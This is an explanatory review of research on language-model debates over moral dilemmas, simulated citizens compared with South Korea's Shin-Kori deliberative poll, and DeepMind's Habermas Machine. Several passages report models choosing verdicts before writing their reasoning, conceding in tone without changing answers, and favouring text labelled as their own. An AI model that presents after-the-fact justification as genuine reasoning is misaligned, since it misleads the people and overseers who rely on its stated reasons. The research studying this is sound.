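| Gemini | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 has blamed the girlfriend and its opponent has blamed nobody. In the second round of a simultaneous debate, inertia multiplies the odds of GPT-4.1's own verdict by 8.31, while conformity multiplies the odds of the opponent's by only 1.30. If nothing else favours either verdict, GPT-4.1 is about six times as likely to stay as to switch. In a sequential debate, the opponent has just repeated its verdict in the current round, which multiplies the odds of that verdict by a further 9.20. The combined factor is about 12, so GPT-4.1 is more likely to switch than to stay. In the first round of a sequential debate, GPT-4.1 has no earlier verdict to repeat,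 so there is no inertia to offset its conformity.

The exact factors depend on how the researchers specify the statistical model. Letting inertia and conformity interact improves the fit and makes most of these estimates smaller, though the differences between language models largely remain. Not all the language models conformed. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but seeing a verdict earlier in the same round roughly halved the odds that it would choose that verdict.

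These results matter for using debates to produce judgements, because whether the man or his girlfriend gets the blame can depend on which model answers first and which is slowest to revise, neither of which is related to how the couple behaved.

### Shared values

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also examined whether models that agreed on a verdict agreed on the reasons. They narrowed a published catalogue of values that researchers had found in conversations with Claude to 48, such as personal autonomy and honest communication, that suit everyday conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation with up to five of these values. The similarity of two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both, so two lists of five with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

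GPT-4.1 appealed more to autonomy and personal boundaries, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, similarity between the models rose by 30% to 60%. For Claude and Gemini, it rose from 0.27 to 0.43. Similarity rose much less in debates that never reached consensus, from 0.27 to 0.31 for the same pair.

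Gemini's labels are rough. When one of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, the similarity to Gemini's labels was only 0.53, not far above the similarity between two models that agree. The difference between the two kinds of debate is still informative because both contain the same kind of error, but what it means is less clear. A model persuaded by an appeal to autonomy would adopt both the value and the verdict, but so would a model that switched for another reason and then repeated its opponent's justification.

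Prompts could change which values the models mentioned. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked for more emphasis on empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages that appealed to it rose from 24% to 48% in debates with Gemini. The number of rounds and the rate of revision hardly changed.

Prompts about the purpose of the debate had more effect on revision. When a prompt gave consensus the same importance as correctness, all three models revised more often. GPT-4.1 had the largest relative increase but still revised least often. Failures to agree fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. When the prompt instead told models to focus on convincing their opponent, failures rose in every pair, to between 15% and 24%.

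### Newer models

Several generations of newer models have replaced the three in these experiments, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen call outdated. The researchers also ran each debate only once. For both reasons, the effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems.

The closest later comparison uses opinion questions instead of moral dilemmas. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions from an international survey. The models included Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. At each turn, Qian instructed the model to look for common ground, stay neutral or attack the other's position.

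These instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed. Between 71% and 96% of replies reported strong agreement under the friendly instruction, and between 10% and 19% under the hostile one. But in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last answer was the same as its first. On this evidence, the newer models behave more like GPT-4.1 did in simultaneous debates than like Claude or Gemini did. The comparison is loose, since the questions were different and Qian's models did not have to reach a verdict together. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a debate by its tone, since a model can concede a lot in its replies without changing its answer.

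### What agreement is worth

Agreement among people or models is weaker evidence for a verdict if they have read each other's answers, because one may have copied another. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much this weakens the evidence by comparing debates among three copies of the same small model with copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

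Their measure depends on ρ, the correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 when the agents are right or wrong independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Three agents are then worth

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that reconsidered alone were still worth between 1.70 and 2.10. Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, three rounds of debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point at most. They also made the group unanimously wrong more often than separate reconsideration did, by 3 to 7 points. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. Anyone who relied on dissent as a warning sign would have had none.

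Models often changed their answers before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answer, just after they had read the others' messages, and made them choose immediately. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, they already chose the answer they would later argue for. The figure was 13% to 35% for copies that reconsidered alone. So the reasoning a model writes after a debate may often justify a choice it has already made. The reasoning in another agent's message still had more influence than the agent's bare answer, including on questions about values. But another agent's text influenced the model more when the researchers labelled it as the model's own earlier response.

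These models were small, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Moral dilemmas pose a more basic problem, because calculating ρ requires marking each answer right or wrong. Batra and colleagues could do this for mathematics, but not for their 220 moral trade-offs, which have no answer key. The Reddit dilemmas have no answer key either, so there is no way to work out how far to discount a consensus about them.

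The verdicts models give before reading each other's responses are better evidence, though weaker than they look. In debates with Gemini, GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in the dilemma in 85% of its first-round verdicts, and Gemini did so in 51%. Two judges who assigned verdicts at these rates without reading the posts would agree about 45% of the time, only slightly less often than the models' 54%. The difference was larger for Claude and GPT-4.1, which agreed on 66% of dilemmas, compared with the 47% expected from their verdict rates alone.

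Discussion can also push verdicts in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or threes and rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit. In dilemmas about harming a person directly, such as pushing one man to his death to save five, all six models found the harm more acceptable in groups than alone, though for GPT-4.1 the effect was clear only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

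Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. An earlier study found that people in groups become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the language models instead became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and familiar people. A researcher who compared only the final ratings would overestimate how closely the simulation matches human deliberation.

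### Rewording the dilemma

If a model is weighing reasons, its verdict should change when the reasons do and otherwise stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva 2026), the same two researchers tested this without any debate. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 Reddit posts in 11 ways and gave the rewritten posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

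Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were run again on the same post. Retelling the story without the community's slang and conventions changed 21% of verdicts when it stayed in the first person and 27% when it moved to the third. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of narrator can subtly alter how intentions come across, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. People's verdicts might shift too, but the study tested only models.

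Other edits added a cue about who was right. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine tends to make her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four changed their verdict and blamed him. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence slightly increased blame for the narrator, which a simple tendency to flatter users would not explain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-defence as a reason to distrust the speaker. People sometimes do the same, but a confident closing sentence is weak evidence of how the man treated his girlfriend.

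How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered most. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts on unaltered posts, as did moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. When the models received the post with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of that is measurement error, because another model inferred the verdicts from free-form advice, and human annotators doing the same task agreed with each other only two thirds of the time. But the models clearly blamed the narrator less often, in 9% of responses instead of 38%. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot without asking for a verdict is much less likely to be told that they behaved badly.

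Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more stable. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19% of their verdicts when the format changed. Verdicts were least stable on dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions most. Ambiguous dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the instability, so this pattern doesn't show that rechecking does harm. These models are now old, and the test is worth repeating on current ones.

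### Grading the reasoning

Many dilemmas have more than one defensible verdict, so some researchers grade the reasoning instead. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. In the case of the nurse with the frail father, a positive criterion might be mentioning that he has no other children, and a negative one might be advising her to leave without telling him. A language model decides which criteria the reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0.

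This only works if the criteria don't favour one conclusion. The researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sample of 30 could miss a small bias, but the result is good evidence against a large one. The criteria are also demanding, since good essays of about 500 words earned only about half the maximum score. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, so scores depend heavily on thoroughness. In several families of models, a smaller model outscored the largest, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps. The researchers therefore also report a score adjusted for length.

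The 14 models tested, all from 2025, were best at avoiding harmful advice, where they satisfied between 72% and 86% of the criteria. They did worse at explaining how to trade off conflicting considerations, with figures ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for the larger Qwen3 model. Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict how well a model did. When told to reason within a particular moral theory, the models did better with Kantian ethics and utilitarianism (about 65%) than with Aristotelian virtue ethics or Gauthier's contractarianism (57% to 58%).

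*MoReBench* is a clear improvement on counting matches with a majority verdict, because it can give credit for good reasoning on either side. But it grades what a model writes, which for closed models is usually only a summary of the reasoning. A model could mention every relevant consideration and still have chosen its verdict beforehand, as Batra and colleagues' models often did. It would help to combine the two methods by removing a consideration that a model called decisive and checking whether the verdict changes.

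### Whether language models reason morally at all

Some philosophers think no such test could show that a machine deliberates morally, because moral deliberation requires consciousness. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue that it will be hard to program machines that reliably make moral decisions, whether or not AI is conscious. An AI that isn't conscious may lack capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. This is less of a worry if the AI is conscious, but it may then have moral standing, which would make it questionable to create it to do people's bidding.

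The second half of the dilemma seems to be more about how people may treat such a machine than about whether it can deliberate. A conscious human assistant also has moral standing and can still give good advice. So the main challenge to moral deliberation by machines comes from the first half.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms, like philosophical zombies, lack the experience needed for moral agency. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without any experience. On this account, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain feels like. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and without values it cannot act for moral reasons. The "values" of such a system would be items on a list with numbers attached.

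Functionalists reply that whether a system reasons morally depends on how it responds to reasons. Semler (2025) discusses several arguments that moral agency requires consciousness, including the claim that moral judgements must have a felt quality. In another paper, Semler describes a possible AI system that has no experiences but can identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them to make decisions. If such a system reliably identified cruelty, gave it appropriate weight and changed its verdict when the facts changed, a functionalist would see no reason to deny that it reasons morally.

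This reply is convincing where the aim is good judgements. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn how bad migraines are and take them into account. Véliz could correctly answer that the doctor has at least felt some pain, but researchers can test whether having felt none makes a system's judgements worse. Véliz's argument is stronger on whether a machine can be held responsible for its verdict, since blame seems out of place for something that cannot care about what it has done.

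Semler's example shows at most that a machine without experience could reason morally. The functionalist standard is demanding, and the models in these experiments met it only in part. They picked out relevant considerations, and other agents' arguments influenced them more than answers alone did. But their verdicts also changed with factors that give no reason to blame anyone: the order of speakers, the narrator's grammatical person and the position of the instructions.

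Behdadi and Munthe think the dispute between these two conceptions of moral agency is confused and of little practical use. They would rather ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume the participants are responsible. The Reddit community is one such practice, since commenters who blame the boyfriend can be asked to defend that verdict and may lose standing if they defend it poorly. A model can also produce a defence when asked, but it has no standing in the community that a poor defence could damage.

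## Simulated citizens compared with a real deliberative poll

Mini-publics are slow and expensive because organisers have to recruit citizens, brief them and train people to run the discussions. Some scholars of deliberation therefore propose simulating a mini-public with a language model. The model plays citizens with different backgrounds and interests, whereas the models in the Reddit debates answered without a persona.

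The procedure needs only a chatbot and a series of prompts. The user names a policy question, asks for ten participants with different stakes in it, and asks which perspectives are missing so that the model can revise the list. The model splits the ten into two groups, and the user supplies background information. Each group lists the values at stake, proposes policies, and discusses their advantages and drawbacks. The groups are reshuffled between stages. Finally, each participant ranks the options. In a trial about mental health in schools, GPT-4o simulated a parent who pointed out that many families cannot afford private therapy and a teacher who asked where students' records would go.

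The proposal's supporters suggest several uses. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated discussion and see how the participants react. A health official facing a new virus could, within minutes, simulate a debate about quarantine and send an edited summary to affected communities for comment. In a classroom where everyone has a similar background, simulated participants could express views that nobody present holds.

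These scholars insist that simulation should complement human judgement. If governments let simulations decide policy, citizens would have to defer blindly to a program and would lose the benefits of taking part, such as knowledge of the issue and trust in politics. Yet the scholars also suggest that a local government short of money could run a simulation in place of a citizens' assembly. The simulation would then have no human deliberation to complement, and its accuracy would matter a great deal.

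The scholars list four things that researchers should check. The simulated participants should represent the real range of views, groups should shift as human groups do, and individuals should change their minds as people do, for instance when they learn more. The resulting judgements should rest on good information and stay the same when irrelevant details change. The scholars leave this testing to future research.

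### Language models as substitutes for people

Some early evidence was encouraging. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from being hit by a car. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

Dillion and colleagues recommended using language models to try out hypotheses and survey questions, and to supplement human data. They warned that a model tends to reduce many people's views to the most common one, so it can act as only a single participant. This seriously limits simulated deliberation, which needs participants who disagree.

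Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that when a model gives a surprising verdict on a new scenario, researchers still have to ask people about it, because the verdict might match human opinion or might only reflect an odd feature of the wording. Moral opinion also changes, while a model's training data come from the past. The need to check with people is an especially serious problem for simulation, because simulated answers are most useful where no human data exist, and without those data nobody can tell whether to trust them.

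In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 of the same scenarios. They changed a few words, or even one letter, so that each sentence looked similar but meant something different. Four language models and 374 Americans then rated the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each American saw either the original or the reworded set.

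| Original / reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across / into a busy intersection | 3.32 / 1.76 | 3.76 / 3.60 |

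The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. On average, rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. One model, Centaur, was trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but it did no better than the general model it was built from.

The human ratings are not a perfect standard either. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection as fairly ethical, probably because some of them read it as "across". All four models are also old, and newer ones may be more sensitive to wording. That would remove the models' error, but a model that interprets a new scenario correctly could still rate it differently from people. Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use language models as participants, though they accept using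 them for brainstorming and piloting materials.

### Simulated Koreans and national surveys

A simulation of a public must also reproduce its disagreements. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* with persona agents, which are language models told to answer as a described person. The team, led from the South Korean university KAIST, used 640 fictional Koreans, each with an age, sex, education, region and life story. The personas answered eight policy questions from two national surveys by choosing between two positions. The researchers ran the study on six models between August and October 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol as the main one.

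GPT-6-sol's personas differed from the human result by 31 percentage points on average, and the other models' personas differed by 23 to 31 points. For example, 61% of people preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave payments, while nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas did. 11% of its personas preferred tax benefits for families to cash support, compared with 56% of people.

GPT-6-sol's personas often got the differences between groups wrong too. When one group of real people favoured a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. For example, people over 60 in the survey were slightly more likely than people under 30 to favour strict penalties for environmental harm, but the older personas were less likely than the younger ones to favour them.

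People within a group also differed from one another far more than the personas did. Jang and colleagues compared respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region on three environmental questions with eight or nine options. Two people from the same group picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time.

More detailed personas did not help much. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 39 when the researchers told the model only that it was a Korean citizen, and 30 when they gave it the four demographic facts. Adding the life story made the agents seem more like individuals but did not bring their opinions closer to the public's; the gap was 31 points.

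### Debates without other speakers

Agents with unrepresentative opinions could still influence one another as people do. To test this, Jang and colleagues put agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent read the discussion so far and spoke once per round for three rounds. After each round, the agents privately chose a side again. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over the debate. On six of the seven questions the researchers could test this way, the even split became a clear majority.

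The researchers compared this apparent persuasion with a control they call a sealed monologue, in which the same agents spoke three times and saw only their own earlier statements. The table shows how many of GPT-6-sol's six agents, on average, ended on the first-named side. Every group started with three agents on that side.

| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 |
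| Environmental penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapting to climate change or switching energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans or housing set aside for young families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The groups' final positions were nearly the same whether or not the agents could hear one another. This was also true for four of the other five models, but the difference was somewhat larger for Qwen-3.8-flash.

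When the researchers repeated the survey without letting the agents speak, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split. Unstable answers alone therefore did not produce the majorities. The researchers also started some groups with all six agents on one side. On six of the seven questions, these groups ended close to where the balanced ones did, so the agents were not just joining whichever side was larger at the start. They seem to have moved towards a position the model tends to take once it writes about the question.

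The agents did influence one another slightly. For any one group, the debate and the monologue differed by about a third of an agent more than two runs of the same monologue did. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one that had closely divided GPT-6-sol's personas in the survey. People also change their minds while thinking alone, and the study had no human version of the monologues, so it doesn't prove that the agents changed sides for different reasons than people would. But the monologues show that when an agent changes sides in a simulated debate, this isn't by itself evidence that another speaker persuaded it.

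How often the agents changed sides depended heavily on one line in the prompt. When the researchers reminded agents of their initial side before the first round, the share who changed sides fell from 48% to 0% for GPT-6-sol and to between 1% and 15% for the other models. Hiding the agents' own statements from them before the private vote partly reversed the drop, so they seem to have kept their side largely because they read what they had already said. They may also have taken the reminder as an instruction not to change.

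None of this is visible in the transcripts. Two other language models scored the debates on the quality of the reasons, concern for the common good, respect, and whether speakers responded to each other. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates on the first three, the only ones that apply to a lone speaker. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored higher on respect and responsiveness than debates in which nearly half the agents changed sides.

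### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues then compared simulated citizens with people who had deliberated. Moon Jae-in, who had promised to phase out nuclear power, became president of South Korea in 2017 and suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. After protests that they were already more than a quarter built, he referred the decision to a deliberative poll. The decision was partly technical and economic, but it also raised moral issues such as the risk to people living near the plant and the waste left to later generations.

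According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the organisers chose 500 people from nearly 6,000 volunteers in a random sample, and 471 completed the process. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures and could put questions to experts for several weeks. They then met for three days in four sessions, each with presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and further questions. Jung (2017) reports in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. Jang and colleagues use 59.2%, the share among participants who chose a side in the last survey.

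The researchers used first-survey records released by the poll's organisers to build 498 agents that matched the panel's mix of initial opinions, sexes and ages. The prompt gave each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that person's opinion. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors, among those who chose a side.

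| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

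All six simulated debates ended with a majority for abandoning the reactors, the opposite of what the panel recommended. Even the closest, GPT-4.1-mini's, was 10 points off. Assuming that nobody would change their mind after the first survey gives a better prediction of 57.0%, which is off by only 2.2 points.

In another version, the researchers told each agent which side its real respondent had first taken. This brought the final shares to between 43% and 54%. But when the respondent's first side differed from the agent's own answer, the agent ended on that first side at least 88% of the time. The improvement therefore came mostly from copying human answers into the simulation.

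The agents did better at telling groups apart. In 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model, they correctly identified which of two groups was more favourable to the reactors. This may be because their profiles included party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked. The simulated levels of support within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. These results are also a reason for caution about proposals to give real people AI representatives, although such representatives would usually have more than five facts about the person.

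The panel's share held steady even though many participants made up their minds over the three-day meeting. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, found that about 130 participants were undecided before the meeting and about 13 afterwards. Combined with the percentages above, this implies that supporters of finishing the reactors rose from about 200 to 270 and opponents from about 140 to 190. The undecided seem to have split in roughly the same proportion as everyone else.

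The share of the panel reserving judgement fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, and the simulations partly reproduced this fall. When agents could reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% did so at first and between 0% and 27% after the debate. GPT-4.1-mini came fairly close to the panel, going from 37% to 9%, but a simulation can match the fall in undecided people and still be wrong about what they decide.

All six models could state the real outcome when asked directly, which could have influenced the results. To test this, the researchers repeated the simulation with a fictional plant and disguised place names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three moved 7 to 26 points further away. Recall of the outcome therefore doesn't explain the errors, and the real name may have made those three models look more accurate than they were.

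### Who an argument comes from

In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent a statement arguing against the side it had taken after reading the summaries. They varied only the label, presenting the statement as the agent's own last turn, with no source, as an expert's words, or as another participant's words. The table shows how many agents switched to the side the statement supported.

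| Model | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93% | 75% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 92% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 81% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85% | 42% | 16% | 11% |

The words were identical, so the strength of the argument can't explain the differences. Batra and colleagues had already found that small models give extra weight to text labelled as their own. Here the effect is very large, and it helps explain why debates and monologues end in similar positions, because an agent that mostly follows its own statements will reach much the same position whether or not others are speaking.

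The expert label made every model *less* likely to switch than no label at all. This is hard to justify as a response to expertise, since a participant in a real poll might reasonably trust a nuclear engineer more than a stranger. Perhaps naming a speaker makes the agent act more like someone with a separate opinion, while it treats an unlabelled statement as background information. The study did not test this, and it did not give people the same statements, so it can't show how much more the agents discount their peers than people do.

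### How far the comparison goes

The simulated discussion was much thinner than the real one. Each summary was only about 340 Korean characters long, and the agents had no expert presentations, question sessions or moderators. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they tested whether the agents reproduce the effect of the three-day session as a whole. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, and five of the six models became less favourable to the reactors after reading them. A fuller or differently worded briefing might have shifted the models' opinions differently, but it could not have fixed the errors in the first survey, which the agents answered before reading anything.

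The comparison also covers only the panel as a whole. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents who changed sides match the people who did. Jang and colleagues add that they tested only six models, three policy areas and groups of six, almost entirely in Korea. A smaller test of only the survey stage, using American personas, found a similar gap of 33 points for GPT-6-sol.

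The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. With it on, a model might consider the other speakers' arguments more carefully, or it might reinforce the position it already favoured. Repeating the sealed monologue with reasoning on would show which.

### Surfacing arguments

Jang and colleagues argue against using simulated participants in place of the public in policy decisions. They are more hopeful about using simulated debates to collect the reasons on each side of a question for people to examine. This requires much less of the simulation. If an agent argues that evacuating Busan would be nearly impossible, a reader can check the claim without knowing how many Koreans share the worry or whether the agent would change its position.

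The evidence for this use is thin so far. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. But the 4.1 is a running total, which can only go up, and other language models counted the reasons. Jang and colleagues also did not compare the agents' reasons with the reasons people give, and they say they lack the data to evaluate this use directly.

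Surfacing arguments may not require a debate. Agents that never changed sides gave about as many reasons as those that did, and more of them argued both sides. Someone who only wants a good list of arguments might do better to assign fixed positions, or to ask one model for the best case on each side. A fair test of simulated debate would include the single-model approach, which costs much less.

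The format of the question also matters. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that only 11 of 53 studies using language models for social simulation included any free-text answers. They argue for more free-text questions because survey researchers have long known that open questions bring out views that fixed options miss. That is a good reason to let agents speak freely, but a person's unexpected answer often reflects something in their life, whereas an agent can draw only on its training and its prompt. The near-identical choices of personas in the same demographic group suggest that unusual views may be the first to disappear.

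A useful tool would have to reveal conclusions like the one the Shin-Kori panel reached. Most participants wanted to finish the two reactors, but Jung reports that 53.2% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, infers that they thought an immediate switch to renewable energy was impractical. The government then resumed construction and ruled out new reactors. A simulation that counts votes for "resume" and "halt" can't capture that position, but its transcripts might contain the argument for it. Researchers could look for that argument and check whether the agents raised the same issues as the panel's groups did in the questions they prepared for the experts.

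Omissions are the main danger, because readers can assess the arguments they see but may not notice a missing one. If the nurse's town simulated a debate before voting on whether to pay for carers, residents might read a dozen good points about taxes and family duty without realising that no one had spoken for the carers, whose wages and hours the scheme would set. The town could reduce this risk by showing carers the arguments and asking what is missing.

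## The Habermas Machine: AI writing group statements for human deliberators

The simulated Koreans held the wrong opinions before they debated. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine avoids this problem by having real people supply the opinions. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the UK should lower its voting age to 16, and an AI system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. The members vote on the drafts and criticise the winning draft, and the system then revises it.

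Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and report experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas because, in their summary, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. Habermas objected to this use of his name, and several scholars doubt that the participants are deliberating.

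### From opinions to a group statement

The system works like a mediator who meets each party in private and then makes a proposal. Participants are in groups of about five but never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write 10 to 200 words on the question, and most give both a position and a reason for it.

The system then uses two language models, both fine-tuned versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The larger one reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The smaller one predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, given what that member wrote. Tessler and colleagues trained it on earlier participants' rankings using the Bradley-Terry model. Freedman and colleagues had used Bradley-Terry to score kidney patients from everyone's pooled choices, whereas the smaller language model makes a separate prediction for each person. The system turns these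 predictions into one ranking per member, and a voting rule picks the winning draft.

The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements, four per round in the data that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reuses to study ambiguous wording. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each participant then privately critiques the winner in writing. The system uses the opinions, the first winner and the critiques to draft new statements, which the group also ranks. Finally, each participant chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

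### Combining the rankings

Suppose five residents of the nurse's town are discussing whether the town should pay for carers. The town would fund carers for everyone who needs them under one draft group statement, only for people on low incomes under another, and for nobody under a third.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Everyone | Low incomes | Nobody |
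| 3 | Low incomes | Everyone | Nobody |
| 4 and 5 | Nobody | Low incomes | Everyone |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Residents 3, 4 and 5 prefer "low incomes" to "everyone", and residents 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to "nobody", so it wins both comparisons by 3 to 2 and becomes the group statement. If only first choices counted, "low incomes" would come last, and "everyone" and "nobody" would tie with two votes each.

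Sometimes no draft beats all the others. In a group of nine, A might beat B by 6 to 3, B might beat C by 7 to 2, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5. A therefore wins.

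The method also satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-identical candidates don't split the vote. This matters because a language model that writes 16 drafts may well write several that say almost the same thing.

A 2022 predecessor combined predictions of how strongly each person would agree with a statement, instead of rankings. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team explain that one version of the predecessor weighed everyone's agreement equally, while another considered only the most dissatisfied member. They now question comparing the strength of one person's preference with another's, and worry that people could gain by exaggerating.

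To illustrate the danger, suppose that residents 1 and 2 each give "everyone" 7, "low incomes" 5 and "nobody" 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Resident 3 gives them 5, 7 and 1, and residents 4 and 5 each give them 1, 4 and 7. "Low incomes" has the highest total, with 25 points to 21 for "everyone". But if residents 1 and 2 write so angrily about means-testing that the model predicts each would give "low incomes" a 2, "everyone" wins by 21 to 19. Their rankings have not changed, so the Schulze method would still choose "low incomes".

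Residents can also misreport their rankings. If residents 1 and 2 pretended to prefer "nobody" to "low incomes", the compromise would lose to "nobody" by 4 to 1, and the Schulze method would leave "everyone" and "nobody" tied. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the system assumes sincerity and that repeat users might learn to manipulate it. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because no actual policy depended on the results.

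### Comparison with human mediators

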